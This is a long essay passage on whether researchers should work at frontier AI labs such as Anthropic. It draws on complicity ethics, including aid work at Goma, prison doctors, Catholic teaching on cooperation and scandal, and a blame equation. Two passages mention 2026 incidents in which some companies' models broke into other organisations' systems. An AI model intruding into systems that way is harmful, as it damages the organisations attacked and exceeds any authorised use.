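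Defenders can reply that the idea was already spreading. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 was urging his new employer to build larger language models. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's trustees, thinks some early acceleration was useful. In his view, if researchers had waited, they would have had far more computing power when they discovered what large models could do, and progress might then have jumped suddenly. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. One objection is that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so early spending may have increased the surplus of computing power instead of reducing it.

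Safety research also contributed to the AI boom. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards controlling stronger systems. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

In 2022 Anthropic kept the first Claude back, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the boom. This is the best single piece of evidence that, by then, a careful lab's absence would have made little difference to the pace of AI development. But Anthropic soon stopped being a follower. In 2023 it was the first large lab to offer a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, and in October 2024 it was the first to release one that could operate a computer for its user. According to a 2023 TechCrunch report, it had also told investors that it planned to build a model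 ten times more capable than any then available.

The best evidence of benefit is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which named dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company would need before going further. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, with Anthropic's public support. So rivals and legislators copied a careful lab, as Karnofsky said they would, although Anthropic has since loosened its own policy on pausing.

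It is harder to say how much danger this removed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained at the time that the name "responsible scaling" implied a lab should keep scaling by default. All the companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 already had safety policies. Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed, because in 2024 it asked California to weaken parts of an earlier, stricter safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

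What would have happened anyway matters for the benefits too. METR helped develop the idea of such policies and promoted it to several companies, and the British government asked leading labs to publish theirs before its November 2023 summit. Some version would probably have spread without Anthropic, though Anthropic's adoption made it harder for others to call such a policy impractical. If *q* is the share of the safety benefit that would have happened anyway, building helps only when *s*(1 − *q*) > *a*(1 − *r*). With the earlier figures and *q* at one half, *r* has to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.6. A lab that applies the replaceability argument to its harms but not to its achievements holds itself to a more lenient standard.

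This evidence suggests when *r* is high, though it doesn't give a reliable value. The labs' early researchers were hard to replace, because few others had the money or the conviction to do what they did. Several companies can now train a model about as good as last year's best, so a lab that only keeps up with them can fairly claim that the race would go on without it. A lab that trains the strongest system yet is hard to replace, as its founders were at OpenAI, and its rivals can cite it as their own reason to hurry.

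## Weighing a contribution: lessons from medicine

A helper who would be easy to replace still contributes to the wrongdoing. Aid workers and prison doctors have often had to decide how much that contribution counts against them, because a patient may die if they refuse.

### The refugee camps at Goma

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers and Hutu militias murdered between 800,000 and a million members of the country's Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then seized power. The leaders responsible for the killing fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them. Some went under threat, and others went because they feared the rebels' revenge. In July cholera broke out in the camps around Goma, a town in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), and killed tens of thousands of people.

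Binet (2003), in *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, reports that once staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had contained the epidemic, they found that the people behind the genocide controlled the camps. These people were diverting aid on a large scale, threatening refugees who wanted to go home, and planning to reconquer Rwanda from there.

Aid agencies had made this easier. Lepora, who has worked for MSF, and the philosopher Goodin devote a chapter to the camps in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The UN refugee agency needed lists of people entitled to food, and militia leaders drew them up, which made it easy for them to steal the food. When the agency hired 300 people to keep order, it let the camp leaders choose them. Crimes of War reports that Rwanda's former minister for women, whom an international tribunal later charged with genocide,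 found a job with a Catholic relief organisation in a camp near Bukavu.

MSF's Dutch section had seen the problem early. On 18 July 1994 it told its teams to keep working while pressing publicly for the killers to face justice, according to a chronology by MSF (2025). In November the aid organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees, but the Council did not send one.

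MSF's national sections then disagreed about what to do. The French argued that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself, so nothing obliged them to strengthen the killers. They left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, and explained their reasons publicly. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed care and they thought there was more to try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, which they called "humanitarian resistance", while the Dutch gathered evidence to put pressure on governments. By July 1995 little had improved, so the Belgians and Dutch decided to leave too, and were out by the end of the year.

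The French decision to leave is easier to defend because the medical emergency was over and other sections were still treating patients. If every section had left, the refugees would have lost far more. But the French protest did not weaken the killers' control over the refugees either.

### Sorting the helpers

For Lepora and Goodin, the wrong in the camps was the leaders' use of refugees as a human shield. The aid organisations had no part in the genocide itself. The book distinguishes the various ways in which other people and governments were involved with the leaders.

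| Term | Meaning | Example from the camps |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operation | Doing one's own part in a shared plan | Radio journalists who spread the militias' propaganda |
| Collusion | Joining in a wrong by a secret or unspoken plan | Politicians of the self-proclaimed government in exile |
| Collaboration | Following someone else's wrongful plan without committing the wrong itself | Zaire's government, accused of letting the killers bring in heavy weapons |
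| Connivance | Tacitly letting a wrong happen | A nurse who said, "I close my eyes and I treat people" |
| Condoning | Forgiving a wrong | An American ambassador who wanted the exiled leaders to share power |
| Complicity simpliciter | Knowingly contributing in some other way | The aid organisations |

Lepora and Goodin's term "co-operation" can mislead readers who know the Catholic one. In Catholic usage, a cooperator helps with someone else's wrong, but Lepora and Goodin's co-operators and colluders are among the wrongdoers and share full responsibility.

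Connivance and condoning count as complicity only if they might contribute to the wrong. In a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) suggest that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may contribute nothing to it. Pardoning an ongoing wrong, however, may encourage the wrongdoer to continue.

The aid organisations were not collaborators, because they did not adopt the militias' plan. Some of their staff may have connived, but the organisations themselves knew too much to count as conniving, since they could see that their supplies kept the camps going and that the leaders would take a share. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the helper hates what the wrongdoer wants.

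### Their measure of blame

Lepora and Goodin put their measure in words first. How much blame an act of complicity deserves is a function of the badness of the principal wrongdoing, the helper's responsibility for the contributory act, the extent of the contribution, and the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They call this *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame so far as the complicity goes, before anyone considers the good the helper did. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the equation:

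*CB* = (*RF* × *BF* × *CF*) + (*RF* × *SP*)

*CB* is complicit blameworthiness, *RF* the responsibility factor, *BF* the badness factor, *CF* the contribution factor and *SP* shared purpose.

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. They count as knowing anything they could and should have found out. If any of these conditions is missing, responsibility in the equation is zero, and so is the blame. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint therefore bears no blame.

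The badness of a wrong does not depend on how guilty the wrongdoer is. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress.

To assess the contribution factor, Lepora and Goodin ask whether the wrong could have happened without the help, how close the help was to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could undo the help, and whether the helper made the plan or just followed it. They also define *centrality*, roughly the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, that require this particular help. If an assassin's gun jams one time in ten, a back-up assassin is essential to the murder in a tenth of the cases, even if the first gun works and she never has to fire.

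Centrality treats the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway more exactly. If a replacement is likely but not certain, the contribution is smaller but not zero. The helper has to judge this by what they could expect beforehand, so a lab cannot clear itself by pointing out later that a rival caught up.

The most important contribution in the camps came before most of the medical work, when the UN set them up without separating fighters from civilians, although international law requires this separation. Lepora and Goodin think the militias could not have abused aid if the UN had separated the two groups. They judge organisations that brought food and water during the cholera epidemic less harshly. Those organisations count as potentially essential to the abuse only if the leaders diverted their supplies to the war and might, in some scenario, have failed without those supplies.

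Oddly, the equation does not multiply shared purpose by badness. Wanting a genocide to succeed therefore adds no more blame than wanting a tax fraud to succeed, unless the scorer allows for the difference when setting the value of *SP*.

### The prisoner between torture sessions

*The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) describes a doctor who has to treat a prisoner whom interrogators have severely beaten. His chances are poor, but immediate expert care would improve them a good deal. She expects the interrogators to torture him again if he recovers enough.

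Lepora and Millum think the doctor can't know whether to treat the prisoner until she finds out what he wants. Only he can decide whether he would rather survive and face more torture or accept a greater risk of dying to avoid it. If he is unconscious, she should do what seems medically best for him and ask when he wakes. One might object that a man in a torturer's cell can't choose freely, but Lepora and Millum reply that he can still reason about what matters to him despite losing his liberty, so ignoring his answer would take away one of the few decisions he has left.

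His answer also affects how complicit she is. Lepora and Millum measure complicity by how much a person assists the wrong and how far they share the wrongdoer's intentions. If the doctor treats the prisoner because he asked her to, she helps the torturers a little but shares none of their aims. Another doctor might give the same treatment because the prison pays her to follow orders. She may say she never wanted anyone tortured, but she earns her pay by deliberately making torture easier. The difference between them would show if the prisoner and the authorities wanted different things, because the first doctor would do what the prisoner wanted.

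A doctor who decides to help should still help the torturers as little as she can. Suppose they want a certificate of fitness for a man with a heart condition. If she refuses, they may kill him by accident, and he has told her that he wants to live. Lepora and Millum would have her report the danger to his heart and leave out anything else his interrogators could use, such as his fear of death. She might also secretly collect evidence for investigators.

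Lepora and Millum don't accept every reason a doctor might have for cooperating with torturers. A doctor who does it for money or promotion has no justification. A credible threat to her life may excuse her, but she should accept moderate risks for her patients' sake. She should also consider whether refusing would make torture less common, since a boycott by doctors might limit what a government can do. But one doctor usually has no evidence that her own refusal would have this effect, and they think she should not neglect a patient's immediate needs for a speculative benefit.

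The conclusion is controversial, because the professional codes forbid any medical complicity in torture. Greg Kaebnick, the editor of the journal that published the paper, said that publication did not mean he thought the argument was right (quoted by Yee in the bioethics news site BioEdge). Lepora and Millum would keep the rules as they are, partly so that a doctor can cite them when she refuses, but would judge the doctors who break them case by case.

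An aid organisation may have reasons to leave that a single doctor does not. The Hastings Center's *Bioethics and Torture* mentions a major humanitarian group that stopped treating detainees in Misrata, Libya, because jailers were bringing some of them for care only to make them fit for more interrogation. Detainees who wanted treatment lost it. But a group that sees many patients can recognise that its clinic has become a regular part of the torture, and its departure will affect the jailers more than one doctor's would.

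### What this means for safety researchers

A safety researcher at a lab is in some ways like the prison doctor. Her work may protect the public from a dangerous product, and it may also make the product fit to sell. Companies will be reluctant to offer their customers a model that gives strangers instructions for making a bomb. The training that prevents this is good for both the public and sales, and no one can do it without having both effects.

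A doctor can ask her patient whether he wants her help, but an AI researcher who says she works for the public has no single person to ask. Lepora and Millum note that Oskar Schindler's Jewish workers wanted him to keep his standing with the Nazis because it protected them. The public has made no similar request of people who work at AI labs. Many people would doubtless prefer a safer model to a more dangerous one, just as a prisoner would prefer a careful beating to a careless one, but they might prefer no such model at all. Legislation is the closest the public comes to giving an answer. The researcher should therefore be willing to tell a legislator that a model is unsafe, even if her employer wants to sell it. If she would not, she is more like a doctor who treats prisoners because the prison pays her.

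She also has to ask whether her care prolongs the danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, since artificial general intelligence could do no harm if nobody built it, and explains that the company chose an approach that would not unduly sacrifice the benefits. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who thinks the benefits are worth the risk. But for someone who thinks that nobody should be building such systems yet, safety work planned on those terms is like medical treatment that makes a prisoner fit for his next interrogation.

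Some of what labs call safety work may not protect anyone. *Safetywashing* (2024) criticises companies for presenting more capable models as safer ones by reporting safety scores that rise with general capability anyway. It recommends that designers of new safety tests report how closely scores track capability, and that researchers focus on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. A researcher could apply this to her own job. If the next model would have behaved better even without her work, that work has mostly helped her employer advertise.

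The MSF sections that stayed had specific ways to use their position, and the Belgian and Dutch sections left when these failed. A researcher can likewise ask whether anything she found has delayed a release or changed a product. Some people stay without such influence because they want to know what the company is doing, or to be there if its managers become more cautious. Those may be good reasons for a while, but they rest on the hope of gaining influence later.

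Lepora and Millum's preference for immediate needs over speculative benefits gives some researchers a stronger case for staying than others. A researcher who catches criminals using a model to attack hospitals is protecting patients now, while the effect of her resignation on the wider race is uncertain. But if a researcher's work will matter only when AI becomes far more capable than people, the benefits of staying are as speculative as the benefits of leaving.

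### Whether safety work makes the eventual harm worse

Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, thinks some safety work that looks useful could do harm. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments can see from problems too obscure for them to notice. He argues that leaders and governments are unlikely to allow a system into use while a visible problem remains unsolved, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward with the hidden ones still unsolved. But a company under enough pressure would release the system anyway, in which case solving a visible problem is simply an improvement. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for careful labs, where an unsolved problem would delay a launch.

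The example of the doomed climber, for whom chalk only leads to a fall from higher up, comes from *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne. Their more general argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the result to be.
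3. Safety measures raise the level of power one should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If these premises are all true, people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject. They consider three groups who might reject one.

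Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety methods to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. For a dart player who can hit the bullseye, hitting its middle tenth may be more than ten times as hard, whereas causing damage needs no precision.

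Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the harm, as nets would for the climber. But the same fallible people would have to put up the nets, and if an AI killed millions, nothing could bring them back. The paper concedes that fixing handles to the rock might still be a good idea, because although they would lead the climber to go higher, she could also grab them as she fell. Work on shutting down or containing a faulty system could be like this.

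Holists, as the paper calls them, think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. If terrorists will certainly destroy a town and a city, and will also destroy a village unless somebody stops them, saving the village is plainly right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be that sure of a final AI catastrophe, and that a small early disaster might prompt people to prevent the larger one.

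That answer contains the main point in dispute. Let *E* be the harm of an early disaster and *L* the harm of a late one, after AI has become much more powerful. Suppose safety research has a probability *q* of preventing disaster altogether, and otherwise only postpones it. If an early disaster would prevent a late one, as a broken ankle might end the climb, the research is worth doing only when (1 − *q*)*L* is less than *E*. If *E* is 10,000 deaths and *L* is eight billion, *q* would have to be above 99.999 per cent.

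But an early disaster might not end the matter. Let *s* be the probability that it would stop developers from going on to the more dangerous systems. Without the research, the expected harm is *E* + (1 − *s*)*L*. The research is then worth doing when

*q* > *s* − *E*/*L*.

Since *E* is much smaller than *L*, this means roughly that *q* must be greater than *s*. Safety research has to be more likely to prevent the final catastrophe than a smaller disaster would be to stop the industry. If *s* is 0.3, research with a 40 per cent chance of success would be worth doing, but research with a 20 per cent chance would not.

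Cappelen and colleagues could reply that if every attempt without safety measures fails early, AI never becomes powerful enough to do the greatest harm. This reply depends on whether developers need safety research to make their systems more powerful. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that small failures do not stop developers, since the companies responsible are still training more powerful models. But nobody died in those incidents, and a failure that killed 10,000 people might have a very different effect.

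On LessWrong, a reader of *AI Safety* pointed out that many people worried about AI want a halt more than any other measure. A halt doesn't help the climber up, so the third premise is false of it. The argument also doesn't apply to research used mainly to show that a system is too dangerous to release. It applies most directly to making powerful systems dependable enough to sell, which is the work labs have the strongest commercial reason to fund.

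### Scoring three jobs at a lab

Lepora and Goodin's equation can help compare jobs. Suppose a lab does wrong by releasing a powerful system without due care. All the numbers here are invented. Badness is 10, responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means wholeheartedly wanting the release whatever the risk.

| Job | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
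|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who helps to train the raw model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Researcher who trains it to refuse harmful requests | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Tester who looks for dangerous abilities | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

The engineer's score is 0.9 × 10 × 0.3, plus 0.9 × 1. Her responsibility is slightly lower than the others' because she hasn't seen all the safety findings, though she could have asked. The engineer ranks first and the tester far behind, as most people would probably expect. The ranking changes if the facts about the lab are different.

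| What changes | Engineer | Researcher | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Customers won't buy the model without the researcher's work, so her contribution is 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| The lab can't release the model without the tester's approval, which she gives, so her contribution is 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| The researcher joined because she wants this lab to win the race, so her shared purpose is 3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
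| The same, but the wrong is ten times as bad | 27.9 | 23.0 | 5.0 |

If customers insist on the researcher's work and the lab also needs the tester's approval, the researcher scores 5.5, the tester scores 4.0, and the engineer drops from first place to last with 3.6. The tester's case also shows that leverage and blame can come from the same fact. Once the lab can't release a model without her approval, she has much more to answer for if she approves a dangerous one, but she also gains the power to prevent its release by refusing.

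The last two rows show the effect of not multiplying shared purpose by badness. When the wrong is moderately bad, the researcher scores higher than the engineer because she wants her lab to win. When it is ten times worse, the engineer scores higher because she contributes more, although neither woman has changed what she does or wants. For a wrong as grave as risking extinction, intentions would barely affect the score unless the scorer also raised the values for shared purpose. A Catholic moralist would object strongly, since in that tradition sharing the wrongdoer's will makes the help formal cooperation, and a graver wrong can only make that worse.

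These figures don't measure any real person's guilt. But two people who disagree about a researcher's job could fill in the table separately and see whether they disagree about what she wants, how much the lab needs her, or how bad the lab's conduct is. They could settle the question of need, at least, by looking at what the lab's customers and release rules require.

### Being partly to blame and acting wrongly

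The scores leave out the good that each person does. Lepora and Goodin think this good can justify an act of complicity, and that it justified medical and logistical help at the height of the cholera epidemic in Goma. They think an organisation should refuse to take part when its complicity does more harm than its aid does good.

An excuse for helping differs from a justification. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Gregory Mellema, points out that people deciding whether to become accomplices want to know whether helping would be justified, and having an excuse doesn't settle that. The clerk at gunpoint has an excuse and scores zero on the equation, but she might still wonder whether she should have pressed the alarm. An engineer who needs the job to keep her visa may also have an excuse without having a good reason to do the work.

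So the person with the highest score is not necessarily the one who should resign. Suppose the researcher's work makes the model saleable, which gives her a score of 5.5, but also stops thousands of serious attacks that a rival's model would allow. She may be right to stay. The tester scores only 0.5, but if her managers ignore her reports and an independent organisation would make better use of her skills, she should probably leave.

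Lepora and Goodin argue that every choice open to the aid workers in Goma, including leaving, was wrong in some way, and that the consequences were therefore the best guide. That may overstate the case against leaving, since the French section withdrew while colleagues were still caring for the refugees. The argument is even harder to apply to a safety researcher with other job offers. She does not abandon a dying patient by declining to join a lab, so she can't say that she had to choose between wrongs. If she joins, she needs to show that the good she does there outweighs her part in the danger, compared with what she could have done elsewhere.

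Lepora and Goodin also think that people who choose a lesser evil should acknowledge it as an evil, and not deny doing any wrong because their own intentions are pure. Once she has the job, a researcher who accepts that she is complicit has a reason to look for ways of helping less, which she would lack if she thought she was doing nothing wrong. Like the prison doctor with the certificate, she can fix the fault that endangers the public and decline to write the sales material that presents the fix as proof that the model is safe.

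## Scandal, public witness and the duty to resist

The researcher who declines to write the sales material has a worry that Lepora and Goodin's equation leaves out. Her work may add little to the danger, but customers, students and legislators will draw conclusions when they see a careful person's name beside a dangerous product. Theologians call this scandal, and it is a serious matter for a safety-focused lab because setting a good example is one of the lab's stated reasons for existing.

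### What scandal means

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas starts from the Greek *skandalon*, an obstacle that makes a walker stumble, and defines scandal (II-II, question 43) as something "less rightly done or said" that gives another person an occasion to sin. An order or a mere example can do this. He calls it an occasion because only a person's own will is enough to make them sin. Someone who follows a bad example is therefore responsible for their own act, though the person who set it is also at fault.

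The words "less rightly" include acts that only look wrong. Aquinas takes his example from Paul. A Christian who dines in a pagan temple without meaning to worship the idol does nothing wrong by eating, but a fellow believer who sees him may conclude that Christians can worship idols. He should stay away out of love for his neighbour. Aquinas also holds that a person can give scandal even if nobody follows his example. Glover, by contrast, counted George's influence on other chemists only to the extent that it changed what they did.

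Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of people who stumble over good acts. Some do so out of malice, like the Pharisees who objected to Christ's teaching, and one may ignore them. Others, the "little ones", do so out of weakness or ignorance. For their sake, one should sometimes hide or postpone a good work until someone has explained it to them, provided the delay is safe. Aquinas adds that anyone who still stumbles after the explanation is probably malicious. That is too harsh, since a person can understand an explanation and not believe it.

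A rival that would have raced anyway, and quotes Anthropic's reasoning because it sounds better than its own, resembles the Pharisees. Anthropic did not lead it astray. But a graduate student who meant to avoid the industry may join it because people she admires work there. A legislator may decide that the warnings must be exaggerated, because nobody would build something they really thought might kill everyone. The legislator's mistake is natural, and a lab invites it by issuing warnings and new models together. Aquinas recommends explanation as the remedy, and Anthropic has explained itself at length, but long essays tend not to reach the people most likely to misunderstand.

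Aquinas also considers a suggestion very close to defensive building, that a person ought to commit a small sin if it would stop someone else from committing a grave one. He answers that this is a contradiction, because an act that one ought to do is not a sin. Circumstances can change what an act is, so a remark that would be a fault if it served no purpose is innocent when the speaker has a good reason for it. On this view, the race could make building right, but it cannot justify building if building remains wrong. Lepora and Goodin disagree, since they think a person can rightly do something that remains wrong in itself.

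### The German certificates

Catholic bishops in Germany spent most of the 1990s arguing over a case of this kind. Reunification had left the country with a liberal abortion law in the East and a strict one in the West. Under the compromise that followed, a woman could have an abortion in the first twelve weeks without punishment if she showed a certificate of counselling. The National Catholic Reporter's *A Wagnerian mix of sex, laws* (1999) reports that the Church ran about 270 of some 1,700 counselling centres, and a Catholic social agency another 160. In some rural areas these were the only ones. The Catholic centres saw about 20,000 women a year, and about 5,000 of them kept the child or gave it up for adoption.

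A reader who does not think abortion is wrong can imagine a prison that needs a doctor's signature before it may flog a man, and a doctor who uses every visit to argue against the flogging with the governor.

Most of the bishops wanted to stay in the counselling system. John Paul II (1998), in *Letter to the Bishops of the German Episcopal Conference*, set out their case fairly. Counselling saved unborn children and helped women in difficulty, and the Church would have to answer for withholding help that the law allowed it to give. He shared the aim and praised the counsellors' good will, but he objected to the certificate they issued. It showed that a counsellor had spoken up for the child's life, and a woman also needed it for an unpunished abortion. He accepted that the certificate was not the decisive cause of any abortion. But he thought that issuing it drew the counsellors, against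 their intentions, into carrying out the law, and created an ambiguity that obscured the Church's witness. He asked the bishops to go on counselling and to stop issuing certificates.

The bishops looked for a way to do both. A working group proposed combining the certificate with a detailed plan of practical help for the mother, and offered three versions of the wording. In *Letter of John Paul II to the German Bishops* (1999), the pope chose the version closest to his request and told them to add a sentence saying that nobody could use the certificate to obtain an unpunished abortion. Abortion clinics kept accepting the certificate anyway. That September the Vatican rejected the compromise, and on 23 November the bishops agreed to withdraw. Their chairman, Karl Lehmann, said, "We have fought and we have lost," according to the National Catholic Register's *After Prodding, German Bishops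 Withdraw From Counseling*.

Lay Catholics were already planning their own centres. Catholic Exchange (2006) reports that the bishops later forbade Church employees to cooperate with the private association Donum Vitae, which was issuing the certificates.

The National Catholic Reporter asked whether the Church had been saving 5,000 lives a year or sharing in 15,000 abortions. Both figures are probably too high. Some of the 5,000 women would have kept the child whoever counselled them, and most of the 15,000 could have got a certificate somewhere else. If other counsellors would have persuaded 4,000 of the same women, the Catholic centres saved 1,000 children a year, which is still a great many for anyone who shares the Pope's view of abortion. In his letters, the Pope objected to what the certificate meant, which was the same however many women a counsellor persuaded, and he did not dispute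 any such estimate.

Glover would have compared this to Dostoevsky's old woman, who kicks other sinners away from the onion that is pulling her out of hell. *Bishops between a rock and a hard place*, which is sympathetic to the bishops, makes a similar complaint in religious terms, arguing that the Church's witness is stronger when it does not desert women in distress. On the other side, a German newspaper thought it odd that people who often blame the Church for compromising too much under the Third Reich should now urge it to compromise on abortion.

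### What the German case means for insiders

A safety researcher who stays at a lab gives much the same reasons as the German counsellors. The process will go on without her, her presence changes some outcomes, and her replacement might care less. She may also sign something like the certificate. Where a lab's rules require safety tests before a release, the test report shows that somebody looked for dangers, but the company also needs it to launch. A tester can spend months finding reasons to hold a model back and then see managers use her signature to release it.

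The sentence that John Paul II added to the certificate failed because the clinics ignored it. AI labs also attach warnings to their products. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about existential risks to humanity, and they still bought the shares. Such warnings are better than silence, but they do not remove the ambiguity if everyone treats the product as they would have without them.

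The comparison does not extend to a lab's founders, because the counsellors did not perform abortions. The founders would be more like a Catholic clinic that performed abortions so that it could counsel the patients first, which the German bishops were not defending. And if building is wrong only when a lab takes too little care, even that comparison may not fit, so the German case cannot settle whether the founders should build.

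The German case also gives the staff limited guidance. John Paul II regarded every abortion as the killing of an innocent person, so he could accept no form of approval. A tester who thinks careful building is permissible can honestly sign for a model she believes is safe enough, but she faces a difficulty when she doesn't believe it is. She can still learn from the German case that staying and signing are separate decisions. She can ask what a reasonable outsider would take her name on the document to mean. If she thinks that meaning is false, she can publish her disagreement or remove her name and still carry on testing.

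Stopping has a drawback. In Germany, the bishops argued that women considering abortion came for counselling because of the certificates. John Paul II hoped that competence and practical help would bring them instead. A tester who refuses to sign may likewise lose her access to unreleased models, and with it most of her chance of finding problems.

### Rubio on the duty to resist

The German argument was about whether to stay or go. Rubio thinks Christians often worry too much about that choice and too little about what they do afterwards. She admires the seminary manualists' patience with people who cannot easily leave a bad workplace, but objects that they asked nothing more of a helper once they had excused her. In *Medico-Moral Problems* (1958), for example, Gerald Kelly considered a nurse whom surgeons ask to assist at illicit operations. He thought whether she could stay depended on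 how often this happened, how hard it would be to find other work, and whether a protest would do any good. In his view, the good she did at the hospital outweighed her occasional help with a wrong.

Heribert Jone was similarly lenient about famine. He held that a person must make real sacrifices for people in extreme need, but only for those he meets. A famine in China or India created no such duty, because it would continue even if he gave away everything he had. Rubio finds that the manuals' writers tended to lose interest in a wrong whenever it would go on without the helper. Jone's reasoning applies the replaceability argument to failing to help.

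Rubio contrasts them with the womanist theologians, African American women who begin from the experience of people who suffer injustice. Shawn Copeland tells the story of Linda Brent, an enslaved woman who escaped her master's abuse and then hid for seven years in a tiny garret at her grandmother's house, where she could hear her children. Other enslaved women who could not run found ways to resist where they were, which Rosita Dean Mathews calls using "power from the periphery". These writers do not expect anyone to be free of all connection with evil. Rubio concludes that avoiding wrongdoing matters less than working against the harm it does, so a person with a good enough reason to keep cooperating also has a duty to resist.

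Bernard Häring, a moral theologian who concluded from the Second World War that Christians must learn to stand up to evil, set a stricter rule. He allowed material cooperation that injures a third party only when it prevents greater harm, to others or to the person cooperating, and he did not accept "just following instructions" as an employee's excuse. A safety researcher can meet Häring's condition if she is right about what her work prevents, but being a small part of a large company is not enough.

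Rubio keeps the manuals' categories of cooperation because she thinks vague talk of complicity can let people avoid responsibility. Somebody who feels guilty about every injustice may overlook the one they earn their salary from. "Complicity is endless, but individual responsibilities are particular," she writes. An engineer at a lab would therefore start with what her own employer is doing.

Her account has two weaknesses for this purpose. It gives no measure of how much resistance is enough, so someone could sign one petition and feel that this justified another year's work. And her most moving examples are women who had almost no way out, whereas most AI researchers could have another job within weeks. Rubio says it is crucial to distinguish people with virtually no power from people with limited power. The easier it is for someone to leave, the more their resistance from inside should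 have to achieve to justify staying.

Rubio also cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote before the 2004 American election that when both alternatives are intolerable and the debate excludes any others, "it is important to choose neither". MacIntyre thought people should resist those who had framed the choice. A critic could apply this argument to the choice between a careful lab and a careless one. Someone inside a lab who accepts the argument but stays would have to work for another option, such as a rule that slows every lab at once.

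### Leo XIV on artificial intelligence

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is a formal letter on the Church's teaching about this subject. Anthropic's Christopher Olah spoke at its launch. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Olah asked for informed critics who would tell the labs when they were failing.

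Leo discusses slowing down in paragraphs 106 and 107 and disarming AI in paragraph 110. The word "disarming" fits a race, but countries generally disarm by agreement, with some means of checking on one another. In Glover's example, a nuclear power disarms alone and is destroyed. That is a reason not to read an appeal for disarmament as an instruction to any one company to act alone. The appeal does give a company a reason to seek an agreement, and a company that lobbied against one could hardly claim to be answering the appeal.

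Leo writes about developers in paragraph 111, and in paragraph 209 about researchers who may cooperate in a wrong without knowing it. Such ignorance is common in AI, where a university group may publish a cheaper way to train models and learn only later who used it. Ignorance may excuse them the first time, but it is a poor excuse for somebody who has seen this happen before. In paragraph 212 Leo discusses the idea that one's own choices make no difference. Glover and Kutz give secular answers to that idea with their examples of the bandits and the airmen.

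Leo neither permits nor forbids defensive building in the encyclical. A Catholic engineer deciding whether she may work at Anthropic therefore has to go back to the older questions about her intention, how close her work is to the wrong, and her reasons for doing it.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with two contractual bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, that the company kept when it loosened its terms for national security customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth applied the supply chain risk label,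 and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He said frontier systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he worried that powerful AI can combine scattered, individually harmless facts into a full picture of anybody's life.

Fourteen Catholic scholars, including Rubio, filed a brief supporting Anthropic under the name Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They endorsed only the company's two refusals. They wrote that they were not backing Anthropic out of any general partiality to it or because they shared its goals for AI. Many of them disagreed with one another about what good AI can do. They also made clear that they were not speaking for the Church.

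They argued that private conversation serves human relationships, and that a government damages those relationships when it collects conversations for its own ends. They also relied on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, because mass surveillance gives a distant authority power over people whose lives it knows nothing about.

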